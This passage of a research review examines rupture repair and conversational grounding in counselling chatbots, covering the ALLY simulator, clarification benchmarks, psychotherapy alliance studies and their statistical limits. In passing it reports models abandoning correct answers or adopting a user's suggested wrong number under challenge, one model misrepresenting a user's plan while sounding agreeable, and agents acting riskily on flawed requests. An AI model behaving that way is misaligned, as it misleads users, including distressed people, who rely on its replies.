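Chai and colleagues built ALLY, a simulator that runs complete sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Two language-model characters, a counsellor and a client, reply to each other, and both use GPT-6 Luna. Chai and colleagues use "repair" to mean rupture resolution. One of their published sessions shows each part of the system in use.

The client, Laura, works at a daycare centre. She forgot to bring a film she had promised the children and now thinks she is the worst instructor there. Before the session, ALLY uses her written profile to work out how she expects people to treat her. She fears that a helper will focus on improving her work, but she wants to stop being so hard on herself.

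The program converts fears like this into three or four triggers per client. Each trigger describes something a counsellor is likely to do, with one way of doing it that stings and another that feels safe. For example, an exercise will sting Laura if the counsellor presents it as a way to become better at her job. The counsellor never sees the triggers, only Laura's intake form, a plan with 12 to 14 goals, the conversation, and its own notes on what she has said.

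After every counsellor turn, another model checks whether a trigger has occurred. Fixed rules then move the client between four hidden states: intact, a micro rupture, a major rupture, and repairing. A partial match to a trigger causes a micro rupture. A clear match, or another match during a micro rupture, causes a major one. The model playing the client receives instructions for its current state.

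The first nine exchanges with Laura go smoothly. The counsellor then asks which aspect of her job she would like to look at, such as planning activities or responding when plans change. She replies, "I don't know. Maybe planning activities." Her hidden state has changed to a micro rupture, but a separate observer model, which can read only what the counsellor can, detects no problem.

The counsellor goes ahead and asks what good planning would look like. Laura answers, "I don't know. Never mind. I'm probably just bad at this anyway." This is now a major rupture, and the observer detects it.

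ALLY has two levels of response. If the observer reports a micro rupture, the counsellor briefly checks in, perhaps by asking whether this is what the client wants to work on. For a major rupture, the counsellor stops the planned work and pursues four repair goals:

- Attend to the change in the client and ask about it.
- Explore what hurt or bothered them.
- Admit what the counsellor contributed.
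- Agree on how to continue.

The counsellor asks Laura how the question felt. She says they seemed to be shifting from how hard she is on herself to how she could do her job better, which made her pull back. Because she has already explained what hurt, the program skips the second goal. The counsellor admits steering her towards planning. Laura asks to go back slowly to the day of the forgotten film, and asks the counsellor to check with her before changing direction.

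ALLY records these wishes and revises the plan. It keeps the original technique, which uses a scale to examine an all-or-nothing judgement, but rewrites four goals. Laura will now use the scale to examine how one mistake turns into a judgement of her whole ability, rather than to rate her competence as an instructor. At the end of the session she can describe how this happens, although "I'm bad at this" still feels true to her.

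### ALLY's results and the rules behind them

Chai and colleagues generated 228 sessions and compared the observer's judgements with the clients' hidden states. The observer detected 57 of 59 major ruptures (96.6%) and 95 of 117 micro ruptures (81.2%). It raised false alarms on only 29 of the 5,635 client replies in which no rupture was under way (0.5%), but that is roughly one false alarm for every five ruptures detected.

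A rupture counted as detected if the observer reported one before either of the counsellor's next two turns. Laura's "Maybe planning activities" would therefore count as detected, even though the observer missed it at first and reported it one turn later, after the counsellor had made things worse. The 81.2% thus includes some micro ruptures that the counsellor had no chance to deal with while they were still small. Counting only ruptures reported before the counsellor's next turn would better measure whether the check-in serves its purpose.

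The counsellor resolved 55 of the 57 major ruptures, but the rules make this likely. In a major rupture, the client is instructed to go on refusing the work until the counsellor "openly addresses what happened between you", and the counsellor's four repair goals direct it to do so. Both sets of instructions draw on the same theory of how therapists resolve ruptures, so the high rate shows that the two sets are compatible. Laura's explanation of what upset her is also very close to the fear in her hidden profile, because the program had given the model the reason she was upset.

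Real clients can be much less forthcoming. In another of Tsakalidis and colleagues' excerpts, a client says they postpone everything, and the therapist asks what they postpone in treatment. The client replies, "Nothing specific." The client also reported a rupture that the therapist had not noticed.

ALLY seldom allows the polite compliance that would be hardest to detect. During a major rupture, the client must not give the counsellor anything usable, and any agreement must be hollow or sarcastic. Under a matching rule, the observer lowers its judgement from major to micro if the client's reply contains usable material. A person who pleasantly completes every exercise but has already decided not to come back would break the client's instructions, and the observer would probably miss the rupture.

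The simulator does produce difficulties in the relationship that are rare in other artificial sessions. A model acting as judge found some difficulty in 124 of ALLY's 228 sessions, but in no more than 18 sessions from any of the five comparison datasets. The judge also gave ALLY's counsellors the highest ratings for skill. Because the same model had written the sessions, Chai and colleagues repeated the ratings with a model from another developer, which also rated ALLY highest.

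They then tested the system on 100 clients with parts of it switched off. Without the repair steps, the average skill rating fell from 4.84 to 4.22 out of 6. Without the revised plan, it fell to 4.66. This suggests that the repair steps matter more than the revision, at least with these clients, who were instructed to stay hurt until the counsellor mentioned the hurt. Almost any other approach would look poor under that instruction.

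Twenty licensed therapists also rated a sample of 20 ruptures, with five therapists per rupture. They saw the client's profile, the surrounding conversation and both versions of the plan. Their average ratings on a five-point scale ranged from 3.52 for the appropriateness of the counsellor's repair plan to 3.72 for the plausibility of the client's reaction. The averages for the counsellor's responses, the client's responses and the revised plan fell in between.

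Chai and colleagues describe the repairs and revised plans as largely appropriate, which slightly overstates the result, since between 53% and 63% of the ratings on each question were 4 or 5. As in Lee and colleagues' study, the therapists had no human examples for comparison. An excerpt from a real session might also have averaged 3.7 for plausibility, because real people sometimes react in ways that look odd on paper. These averages aren't comparable with Lee and colleagues' 2.99, because the two groups of experts answered different questions about different material.

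### What a simulated client can prove

ALLY records which turn caused a rupture with a simulated client and when the rupture began, so researchers can find the exact point at which a counsellor model should have detected it. This is harder in a human session, where the client may not know why they went quiet, and the therapist and the observer may each have a different explanation. Researchers can also give the same simulated client to two models, or to one model before and after a change in its instructions, which is impossible with a real client because they can't repeat a first session.

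This makes simulation better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. If a model continues with its exercise after a simulated client says "Never mind" and calls themselves useless, it will probably miss subtler signs too. If it responds well, researchers learn only that it can handle the kinds of rupture someone thought to write. Chai and colleagues say that their simulated clients tend to show strain more clearly than real ones, and that their detection rates shouldn't be applied to real counselling or even to other simulators.

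Researchers could learn more from the method by making the signs of rupture progressively harder to see. They could begin with a client who openly refuses an exercise, continue with one who agrees but forgets to do it, and end with one who does everything asked but becomes slightly more formal. Finding the point at which a model stops detecting ruptures would be more useful than a single percentage. Having human therapists read the same transcripts would show whether the ruptures a model missed were detectable from the text.

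No adjustment can show whether a repair would satisfy a person, because the simulated client forgives when its rules are met. A real client might find the counsellor's apology embarrassing, prefer to drop the subject, or accept the apology but trust the counsellor a little less. Real users can also close the window, whereas ALLY's clients stay until the plan is finished or the session reaches 40 exchanges.

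### Ruptures between real users and deployed models

Neither of the two studies observed anyone having a rupture with a chatbot they had gone to for help. Lee and colleagues say further work is needed to confirm whether their findings extend to live conversations, and Chai and colleagues ask for more real-world data. Some complaints from real users sound like ruptures, such as one smoker's comparison of Aipaca to "a helicopter mom". But the researchers who reported that complaint weren't coding for ruptures, and the published excerpts don't show how the chatbot responded to the strain.

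ALLY also doesn't cover ruptures that build up over weeks, because it simulates only single sessions. A user might forgive one piece of irrelevant advice but be less patient the tenth time. A chatbot that keeps no memory of earlier conversations can't detect that it is repeating a mistake, whereas a human therapist would remember having apologised for it.

Existing tools would be enough for a first study of real conversations. Users who agreed to share their chats could answer the question about tension that Tsakalidis and colleagues used, and two trained coders could apply the 3RS without seeing the answers. Researchers could ask the chatbot the same question after each conversation. This would produce a table like the one for human therapists and show how many user-reported ruptures the chatbot missed.

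People who leave mid-conversation would be the hardest to reach. They may have left because of a rupture, because the advice worked, or because they were interrupted, and they are the least likely to fill in a questionnaire. A short follow-up message the next day would reach some of them. Without it, most respondents would be users whose ruptures were mild enough for them to stay.

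## Experiments and chat logs on conversational repair

Researchers have studied misunderstandings between people and chatbots far more than ruptures. Misunderstandings are easier to find in chat logs because users often write something like "no, I meant". A chatbot that ignores enough of these corrections may also cause a rupture.

### How people fix misunderstandings

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks set out the basic organisation of repair in 1977. As Lachenmaier and colleagues summarise it, a repair has three parts. The trouble source is whatever causes the difficulty, which can be even a correct word that the listener didn't catch. The initiation signals that something needs attention, and the completion deals with it, for example by correcting or explaining. Either party can initiate or complete a repair. The invented examples below use the sleepless carer again.

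| Who initiates | Who completes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | The carer writes, "He fell in May, no, June." |
| Listener | Speaker | The helper asks, "Keep what up, the nights or having him live with you?" The carer answers, "The nights." |
| Speaker | Listener | The carer can't think of the name for a visit to check a house for hazards, and the helper supplies it. |
| Listener | Listener | The carer writes, "So I've got insomnia." The helper replies that it sounds more as if the carer stays awake to listen. |

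People generally prefer speakers to correct themselves. In counselling, there is another reason for this preference, since clients usually know best what they meant. In typed chat, people correct many of their slips before pressing send, so those slips never appear in the log.

Sometimes neither party realises there is a problem until the reply. The carer said they were "sleeping badly", the chatbot suggested a regular bedtime, and the carer then explained that they could get to sleep fine. Analysts call this third-position repair, in which the original speaker corrects a misunderstanding that the reply has revealed. In 1992 Schegloff described this position as "the last structurally provided defense of intersubjectivity in conversation" (quoted in Bensen, 2026, *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*). Intersubjectivity here means shared understanding. If the speaker lets the misunderstanding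 pass, conversation has no later place set aside for catching it.

This defence works only if the speaker notices. Bensen describes a coding session in which the user wanted to abandon a framework for the day but planned to come back and unify the code later. The model replied "Got it", praised the decision, and promised a plan that ruled out unifying later. The reply sounded attentive but turned a postponed commitment into something to avoid. Models from ten families later read the exchange, and none identified the reversal without help. Bensen chose and scored this example alone, so it shows only that such a reversal can happen. In counselling, a chatbot might answer "I'm not angry with him" with "your anger makes sense", and a tired person could easily miss the mistake.

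### Grounding acts in chat logs

Repair is part of grounding, the process by which people establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on. To measure grounding, researchers count grounding acts, such as acknowledging a message, asking what it meant, or asking a follow-up question that builds on it.

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for these acts in conversations with OpenAI models from WildChat (a public collection of ChatGPT logs) and from Microsoft's Bing Chat logs. For a human comparison, they used MultiWOZ, a collection of booking dialogues in which one crowd worker played the customer and another the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled every turn.

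In the chatbot logs, users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the chatbots in 2% of theirs. The chatbots "over-responded", giving more than the user had reasonably asked for, in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant. Users corrected the chatbot or rephrased their own request in 23% of turns, compared with 7% in the booking dialogues. Among WildChat users with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with another attempt at a request from the previous half-hour.

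The paper's abstract says the models are three times less likely than humans to clarify, but the humans in that comparison are the chatbots' users. The people who played the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so these figures don't show that chatbots clarify less than human assistants do. There is better evidence that chatbots ask fewer follow-up questions than human assistants, since users asked 15.6 times as many as the chatbots but only 1.7 times as many as the people who played the assistant.

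Booking dialogues are a weak standard for counselling. A person booking a hotel needs to give a date, an area and a price, and a crowd worker playing the customer has no real trip to worry about. A counsellor often has to find out what the problem is before asking such specific questions.

The measurements are also open to doubt. Three of the researchers labelled sample conversations to check the automatic labels, and much of their early disagreement was over whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. Their check of GPT-4o-mini included only seven clarifications. The published sizes of the three datasets each work out to exactly two messages per conversation, which is too short to contain the longer runs of trouble that the study also reports.

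In those runs, one problem often followed another. The chance that a WildChat user's first codable turn addressed a failure, by correcting or rephrasing something, was 0.12. If the previous turn had done so, the chance rose to 0.30. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. Shaikh and colleagues describe these failures as compounding, which suggests that an early misunderstanding causes later ones. The increase could also arise because some requests are harder than others. If one conversation in five had a 41% chance of trouble at every turn and the rest had a 5% chance, the overall rate would again be about 0.12, and the rate after a first problem would be about 0.29, even though no problem had caused another.

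### Whether models ask when they should

The same researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a small model to predict, from the opening message alone, what the user would do after the chatbot's reply, and kept the messages for which the prediction was confident and correct. A model taking the test should ask for clarification if the original user went on to correct the chatbot or ask what it meant, and ask a follow-up question if the user went on to develop the request. Otherwise, it should just answer.

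Seven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23.2%, and the best scored 27.0%. Choosing at random would give 33%. The models answered without asking a question in 96.1% of cases where none was needed, but asked the right kind of question in only 2.2% of the other cases. A program that never asked anything would score 24.0% on the published test set, about the same as these models.

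A program that always asked for clarification would score 50.3% on RIFTS, which makes the researchers' own remedy less impressive than it looks. They used their predictor to decide when to tell Llama 3.1 8B to ask a question, which raised its score to 54.5%. RIFTS can show that a model hardly ever asks, but a high score may only mean that it asks a lot. Some of the expected questions are also debatable. One user asks what causes tailbone pain, and a short list of common causes would help many people without clarification. Another message, about a friend who doesn't want to help, is closer to a helping conversation and much harder to answer well without knowing more.

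The published RIFTS scores stop at models from early 2025. The closest evidence for newer models is VagueBench, from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built it by removing information from 250 complete requests to a commercial assistant. One request was to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications. They first removed the word "summarize" and then nearly everything else, leaving "Help me work on this article".

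| Model | Asked when only the aim was unclear | Asked when the details were missing too |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |

These are recent models, though not the strongest available today. The first column is weak evidence of a fault, because most readers could guess that somebody who wants five bullet points wants a summary. The second column is stronger evidence. Replies that answered the request and ended with a question probably counted as answers, so the models may have asked more questions than the table shows. But in those replies they still answered before hearing what the user wanted.

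Instructing a model to ask more questions didn't make it better at judging when to ask them. With such an instruction, the open model Qwen3.5-27B asked in 38.4% of cases when the aim was unclear, 47.2% when the details were missing too, and 42.8% when the request was complete. Since it asked nearly as often when it had everything it needed, the instruction mostly just made it ask more, though Zhang and colleagues take the increase as proof of a suppressed ability. *DRIFT-BENCH* found the same problem in agents that carry out tasks, which sometimes take risky actions on a flawed request instead of asking about it.

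In spoken conversation, a listener may also simply not hear something. In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blanked out the part of each recording that contained the answer to a question. A model received full credit for saying what was missing and asking for it, and half credit for a plain "I don't know". On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 77.3% correctly when it could hear the answer but scored only 1.0 out of 100 for repair when it couldn't. Gemini 2.5 answered 99.5% correctly and scored 63.0 for repair on that set, but only 65.7% and 11.2 on another with longer, noisier recordings. A model on a telephone helpline could therefore understand clear speech well and still guess at the words it missed.

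### Questioning the answer to a sum

A chatbot that guesses can still recover if it responds well when the user objects. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested this with 2,511 solvable and 2,600 unsolvable math problems. In one unsolvable problem, a child places minus six crayons in each of 16 rows. A model that simply multiplies will answer that she has minus 96 crayons.

After each model answered, the researchers separately tried three follow-up questions: "Are you sure?", a question asking whether the model was sure its particular answer was correct, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" They chose 36 because it was never the right answer. The ranges in the table cover all three questions, except where noted.

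| Model | Solvable sums right at first | Unsolvable sums recognised at first | Right answers to solvable sums kept | Wrong answers to unsolvable sums kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99.2–99.5% | 73.1–76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98.0–98.3% | 43.0–48.4% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97.0–99.7% | 76.7–92.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 95% | 18% | 56.6–69.1% | 43.5–51.2% |
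| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 63.1–92.2% | About 40% (first two questions) |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 mostly kept their answers whether they were right or wrong. DeepSeek changed its answers readily, which helped when it was wrong and hurt when it was right. It corrected 62–70% of its wrong answers to solvable sums, but it had few of those to correct. Out of 100 solvable sums, it would have fixed about three answers and abandoned about 36 good ones. (The paper's appendix puts DeepSeek's accuracy after questioning at 37%, but the figures in the main text imply about 62%. It lost a lot of right answers either way.)

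Claude stayed steady on solvable sums but was swayed by a suggested number on unsolvable ones. It gave that number, 36, as the answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable sums, while GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt it. One likely reason for Claude's pattern is that a model has a calculation to go back to only when the sum is solvable.

All five models are older than today's best, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The researchers also told the models to put their final answer in a box, which may have encouraged them to give a number when they should have objected to the question. The finding that first answers didn't predict later behaviour seems more likely to last. GPT-4o and DeepSeek differed by two percentage points on solvable sums, but the gap widened when they were asked whether they were sure. The models' wording also diverged. A simple classifier could identify which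 of the five had written an answer 59% of the time for first answers and 85% of the time for answers to the follow-up question.

Lachenmaier and colleagues describe follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" as third-position repair, but these questions challenge the model's words without clarifying what the user meant. The carer, by contrast, corrected a misreading of their own words and supplied new information. Studies closer to the carer's situation are rarer and older. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Balaraman and colleagues in which GPT models often failed to use the correction a user had just given them.

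### Whether preference training is to blame

A popular explanation for why models ask so few questions is that developers tune them on comparisons of single replies. A person judging one reply will often prefer a full answer over a question, since the question helps only later in the conversation. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, using models that developers have long since replaced.

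Researchers first had GPT-3.5 write the supporter's turns in 100 emotional support chats, giving it the real conversation up to each turn. It asked follow-up questions in 10.8% of turns, compared with 27.9% for the human supporters, and never asked for clarification, which the humans did in 3.1% of turns. It also gave far fewer acknowledgements, but the researchers counted only messages that contained nothing else, so a message that said "I understand" and then gave advice did not count.

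The researchers then trained an open model, Mistral 7B, first on examples of good replies and then on comparisons between preferred and rejected replies, saving copies along the way. The examples made no clear difference. As training on comparisons continued, the model agreed less with the human supporters about when to use each grounding act, with correlations between amount of training and agreement ranging from −0.70 to −0.89. A plausible reason is that in the comparisons, which another model had generated, preferred replies contained a question less often than rejected ones (13.8% versus 18.4%).

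The paper also concludes that this training reduced the number of grounding acts, but its results support this claim less well. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of Mistral's turns, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1% and clarifications from 0.5% to 0.9%, so the total rose slightly. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human preferences, grounding acts became 7–12% less frequent and agreement with human timing fell by about 40%. Training on comparisons therefore seems to have harmed the timing of these acts more than their number.

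Newer work shows that later training can greatly change this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on whole exchanges with a simulated user who held back information. At each point in a conversation, another model proposed several questions, and the training favoured those that recovered missing information or led to a better final answer. The trained model asked questions in 88.4% of cases when the aim was unclear and 91.2% when details were missing too, but in only 5.2% when the request was complete. This is strong evidence for a remedy that looks beyond the next reply, but weaker evidence about the cause, because the researchers didn't compare models before and after ordinary preference training.

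Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide similar support in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*. They compared four versions of one Llama model that differed only in their later training. The versions hedged in 16% to 40% of their replies, depending on both the version replying and the version it was answering. The study provides little evidence about repair, because its method of detecting repair from a list of phrases barely agreed with a language model's judgement (kappa 0.01 to 0.03). This suggests that searching chat logs for stock phrases may be an unreliable way to count repairs.

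Other evidence doesn't fit the explanation. Shaikh and colleagues note in their log study that models tend to follow instructions even before they are trained to, probably because their initial training text contains so many how-to articles. Lachenmaier and colleagues cite work in which models asked more clarifying questions than people, and kept asking more as the conversation went on. When Baldo and colleagues told models to write two sentences and do one thing at a time, the models asked questions more than twice as often as clinicians did. It would be surprising for such a short instruction to have this effect if preference training always suppressed questions.

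Preference training is probably one of several causes, and its effect probably depends on what the comparisons reward. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same conversations. Raters for one copy would see only the competing replies, while raters for the other would also see what the user wrote next. If the second copy asked better questions and made better use of corrections, there would be a much stronger case that the single-reply format is a cause.

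### From sums to distress

Whether a helper should give way to a distressed client depends on what the client is objecting to, and there is no answer key to check against, as there is for sums. If a carer writes, "I'm not anxious, I'm angry with my brother", the helper should normally accept this, because the carer is the authority on what they meant. But if the carer asks, "Shouldn't I just give Dad one of my sleeping tablets?", the helper should hold firm however often the carer repeats the question. The sums, like multi-turn tests of sycophancy, mainly cover the second kind of objection. GPT-4o's stubbornness might be useful there but a serious fault when a client is correcting a misreading of their feelings.

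Clients can also be wrong about their own feelings. Someone may deny on Monday that they are angry, then bring up the anger themselves on Thursday. A helper can accept the denial for now and stay alert to what the client says later, but a test that scores only the next reply would miss this. VagueBench avoids the difficulty by fixing in advance what its simulated user wants. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences can emerge or change during a conversation, and this must be even more common when someone is discussing how they feel about caring for their father.

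Clarifying questions can raise satisfaction without improving understanding, so satisfaction is not a reliable substitute for an answer key. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a chatbot to help with everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Its recommendations sometimes broke a stated requirement. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. They felt better understood and more satisfied than the other half, but they spent less time reading the recommendation (an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81) and accepted more of the flawed recommendations unchanged (52%, compared with 39%).

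People who had answered questions were more likely to accept a flawed recommendation when the flaw was in the part of the decision they had been asked about. For example, someone who said they wanted to install the lock themselves might receive a suitable lock that would arrive a week too late. They accepted 60% of these recommendations and 43% of those with a flaw elsewhere. Part of the effect may be that these recommendations matched their stated preferences better, which is a sensible reason to like them. Still, a carer may be less inclined to check a chatbot's next paraphrase after it has asked thoughtful questions about their nights.

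Users may also stop correcting a chatbot because correcting it doesn't seem to help. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a joint task in which people guided an AI worker, sometimes without being able to see what it saw. When the partners lacked a shared view, both sides put less effort into grounding, although the researchers had expected more clarification and repair. The AI often failed to clarify even when asked. A drop in corrections in a chat log could therefore mean that the chatbot has begun to understand the user or that the user has given up.

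Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing whether a correction changes the model's replies. They could take a real conversation in which a client corrects the chatbot, and make a second copy in which the client's message is just as long but contains no correction. The model would then write the next reply a hundred times for each copy. If it offered the carer a breathing exercise equally often in both, the correction would have made no difference. If the replies differed, clients or trained readers would still have to judge whether the correction had improved them.

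## Whether turn-level measures predict how people fare

A carer may sleep no better after using a chatbot that acts on corrections, even though it seems better than one that ignores them. Psychotherapy researchers have spent decades looking for links between what happens in a session and how the client fares afterwards. They have found many correlations, mostly modest, but much less evidence that changing how a helper talks changes how the client fares.

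### Alliance and recovery

The largest body of evidence is on the working alliance. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 studies and found a correlation of 0.278 between the alliance and how well therapy worked. In a separate analysis of 23 samples of people who had therapy by internet, video or telephone, the correlation was 0.275. The link also seems to hold in text-based therapy with human helpers. *Responsible Relations*, a review of such therapy, reports that a better alliance predicted better outcomes in six of the seven treatments where researchers had tested this.

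A correlation of 0.278 accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcome. If alliance and outcome both follow a bell curve, about 59% of clients with an above-average alliance will have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of other clients. The correlation is useful for describing large groups of clients but of little use for predicting how any one client will fare.

The alliance is not a turn-level measure. Flückiger and colleagues point out that nobody can code a single response as "the alliance", although a sequence of turns can strengthen or disrupt it. In one session they quote, a client laughs and calls the thought diary he is supposed to keep "damned silly stuff". The therapist asks whether he means his thoughts or the diary. The client says it's a bit of both, and that it's hard work. Several turns later he talks about the "wild dog" he was before he married and admits he is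 afraid to look honestly at that side of himself in therapy.

A coder could record the first remark as a complaint about an activity, but the useful part is how the therapist got from the complaint to the fear behind it. The 295 studies don't show that handling a complaint this way helps, because they relate an overall alliance score to an outcome.

### Why the correlation does not settle cause

A good alliance may help people recover. Alternatively, people who are already recovering may think better of their therapist, or hopeful, sociable people may both get on with therapists and recover faster. The timing of the measurements fits more than one of these explanations. The correlation was 0.22 when researchers measured the alliance in the first five sessions and 0.30 when they measured it near the end, by which time clients had a fair idea of whether therapy was working.

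In 66 studies that reported the correlation both with and without adjustment for other influences, it averaged 0.22 with adjustment and 0.25 without, and the difference was not significant. Severity at the start and early improvement are therefore unlikely to explain most of the link, but researchers could not adjust for influences they had not measured.

Researchers can also follow the same people from session to session. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) combined 17 datasets from nine countries, with 5,350 participants, and examined the first seven sessions. It compared each patient's sessions with that patient's own average, so a generally friendly temperament could not produce the result.

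Alliance ratings and symptoms were linked in both directions. When a patient rated the alliance one standard deviation above their usual level, their symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations lower than usual. When symptoms were one standard deviation worse than usual before a session, the patient's alliance rating afterwards was 0.148 standard deviations lower. The second link is larger, but it usually spans a 50-minute session, while the first spans about a week.

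Comparing people with themselves still doesn't account for events that affect both measures. If the carer's brother took their father for a fortnight, the carer might sleep better and also feel more warmly towards whoever was helping. The patients also supplied both ratings, so a passing mood could have affected both.

An experiment would avoid these problems, but researchers can't ethically assign patients to a poor alliance, as the 2018 meta-analysis acknowledges. They can train some therapists in a skill and see whether those therapists' patients do better. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (2019) reports both correlational evidence and evidence from training studies. In 11 studies with 1,314 patients, those whose ruptures were repaired had better outcomes than those with unrepaired ruptures (r = 0.29, 95% CI 0.10 to 0.47). But patients with unrepaired ruptures may also be more severely ill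 or have harder lives outside the sessions.

Six further studies compared therapists who had training or supervision in rupture resolution with therapists who had not, 276 in all. The correlation between training and patients' outcomes was 0.11, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.30. That interval includes both no benefit and a benefit as large as the correlation in the other 11 studies, so the result doesn't show that training is useless. The training may also not have changed what therapists did in sessions, which only recordings could establish.

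### Clients' talk of change

Motivational interviewing has a more specific theory than most therapies. The theory is that a skilled helper draws out change talk, which leads the client to change. Researchers can test each step by coding the helper's and client's turns and measuring the client's behaviour later.

*A meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process* (2018) covers 36 studies with 3,025 participants. When therapists used more of the recommended skills, clients voiced more arguments for changing (change talk, r = 0.55) but also more arguments against it (sustain talk, r = 0.40). One likely reason is that longer or livelier sessions contain more of all three.

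Proportions largely avoid this problem, and they give much smaller figures. The share of therapist behaviour that followed the method correlated at 0.11 with the share of client talk that favoured change, which correlated at −0.16 with later risky behaviour, such as drinking. If following the method affected risky behaviour only through client talk, these figures would imply a correlation of about −0.02 between following the method and later risky behaviour.

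When the meta-analysis treated the two kinds of talk separately, more sustain talk predicted a worse outcome (0.19), but change talk did not significantly predict the outcome. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, which includes a trial of counselling for harmful drinking in Goa, India, reaches a similar conclusion. Helpers may therefore do more good by not provoking arguments against change than by drawing out statements in favour of it.

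Helpers can also elicit either kind of talk through the questions they ask. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* presents a transition analysis of 66 sessions with people who had schizophrenia. When therapists asked about not taking the medication, 58% of the replies were sustain talk and 8% were change talk. When they asked about both sides, 19% were sustain talk and 36% were change talk. People mostly answer the question they are asked, so a chatbot that asks what would be good about quitting will collect reasons to quit, whether or not the user has become more willing to do so.

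A randomised trial led by Morgenstern tested whether drawing out change talk reduces drinking. It assigned 139 problem drinkers to full motivational interviewing, a "spirit-only" version, or no therapy. The spirit-only therapists were empathic and respected clients' choices, but did not use the techniques meant to steer them towards change. According to the Recovery Research Institute's *Testing the active ingredients of motivational interviewing to reduce alcohol use*, all three groups received brief advice, and full motivational interviewing drew out more change talk than the spirit-only version. Over eight weeks, average drinking fell from about 30 to 25 drinks a week, with no difference between the groups.

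The participants had volunteered because they wanted to drink less, so they may not have needed help finding reasons. With 139 people in three groups, the trial could also have missed a small benefit. An earlier pilot by Morgenstern, Kuerbis and colleagues (2012), in *Motivational Interviewing*, found that the full version reduced drinking faster, and that change talk accounted for its advantage over the spirit-only version in the week after the first session. The researchers had not planned that analysis, and the groups again had similar results by the end. The therapists in both studies changed the conversation, but the researchers detected no lasting difference in drinking.

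### Empathy and the client's next turn

Most of these studies relied on human coders, which kept them fairly small. Chen and colleagues' *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy* used language models to score a much larger collection of transcripts from Alexander Street, a commercial library. The analysis covered 119,233 client turns from 1,573 sessions, but only 37 clients.

The models scored how empathic each therapist turn was and how far it explored the client's experience. They scored each client turn for self-disclosure and nine emotions, and each session for rapport, the bond between client and therapist. Their agreement with human raters, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. Chen and colleagues had first used GPT-4o-mini for everything, but its agreement on fear, anxiety and depression was below 0.50, so they rescored the emotions with Gemini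 3.5 Flash. The human raters were students with some training in psychology, so these figures don't show how closely the models would agree with clinicians.

The researchers then estimated how each client turn related to the therapist's turn just before it and to rapport in the previous session. The table gives the main standardised coefficients, where 0 means no relation.

| What the client expressed | Empathy in the turn before | Exploration in the turn before | Rapport in the last session |
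|---|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure | 0.086 | 0.086 | −0.003 |
| Sadness, fear, anxiety, depression | 0.118 | 0.078 | −0.017 |
| Anger, contempt, disgust | 0.020 | −0.011 | −0.004 |
| Enjoyment | −0.037 | −0.041 | 0.017 |

All the coefficients for empathy and exploration are statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with so many turns, but they are small. Even the largest, 0.118, corresponds to little more than 1% of the variation in what clients expressed. For rapport, only the link with enjoyment was significant, and barely so (P = .04). A second statistical method gave broadly the same results, except that the link between rapport and sadness, fear, anxiety and depression became marginally significant.

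Chen and colleagues write that clients "became more willing" to share after an empathic or exploring turn. The analysis can't show this, because it did not adjust for what the client said before the therapist spoke. Suppose a client begins to describe their father's fall. The therapist replies with sympathy and asks what happened, and the client continues the story. Both of the client's turns would score high for disclosure and fear, and the first may be why the therapist was sympathetic.

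The rapport result is also limited to differences between a client's own sessions, because the researchers standardised every measure within each client. They could test whether a client disclosed more after a session with better rapport than that client's usual, but not whether clients with better rapport overall disclosed more, which is the comparison most research on alliance and outcome makes. A model scored rapport from the transcripts, and its scores may differ a good deal from what the clients felt.

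None of this measures how the clients fared. Expressing more sadness may be a step towards recovery, or the client may just have been sad during that session. The transcripts didn't include symptom scores that could distinguish the two.

### Trials of conversations with AI

Trials of chatbots usually measure symptoms or well-being but seldom connect these outcomes to particular turns. The 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat depression, anxiety and eating disorders, compared its users with people on a waiting list. This comparison tests the whole program and can't show which kinds of reply helped.

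Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a much larger trial, with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Most talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice.

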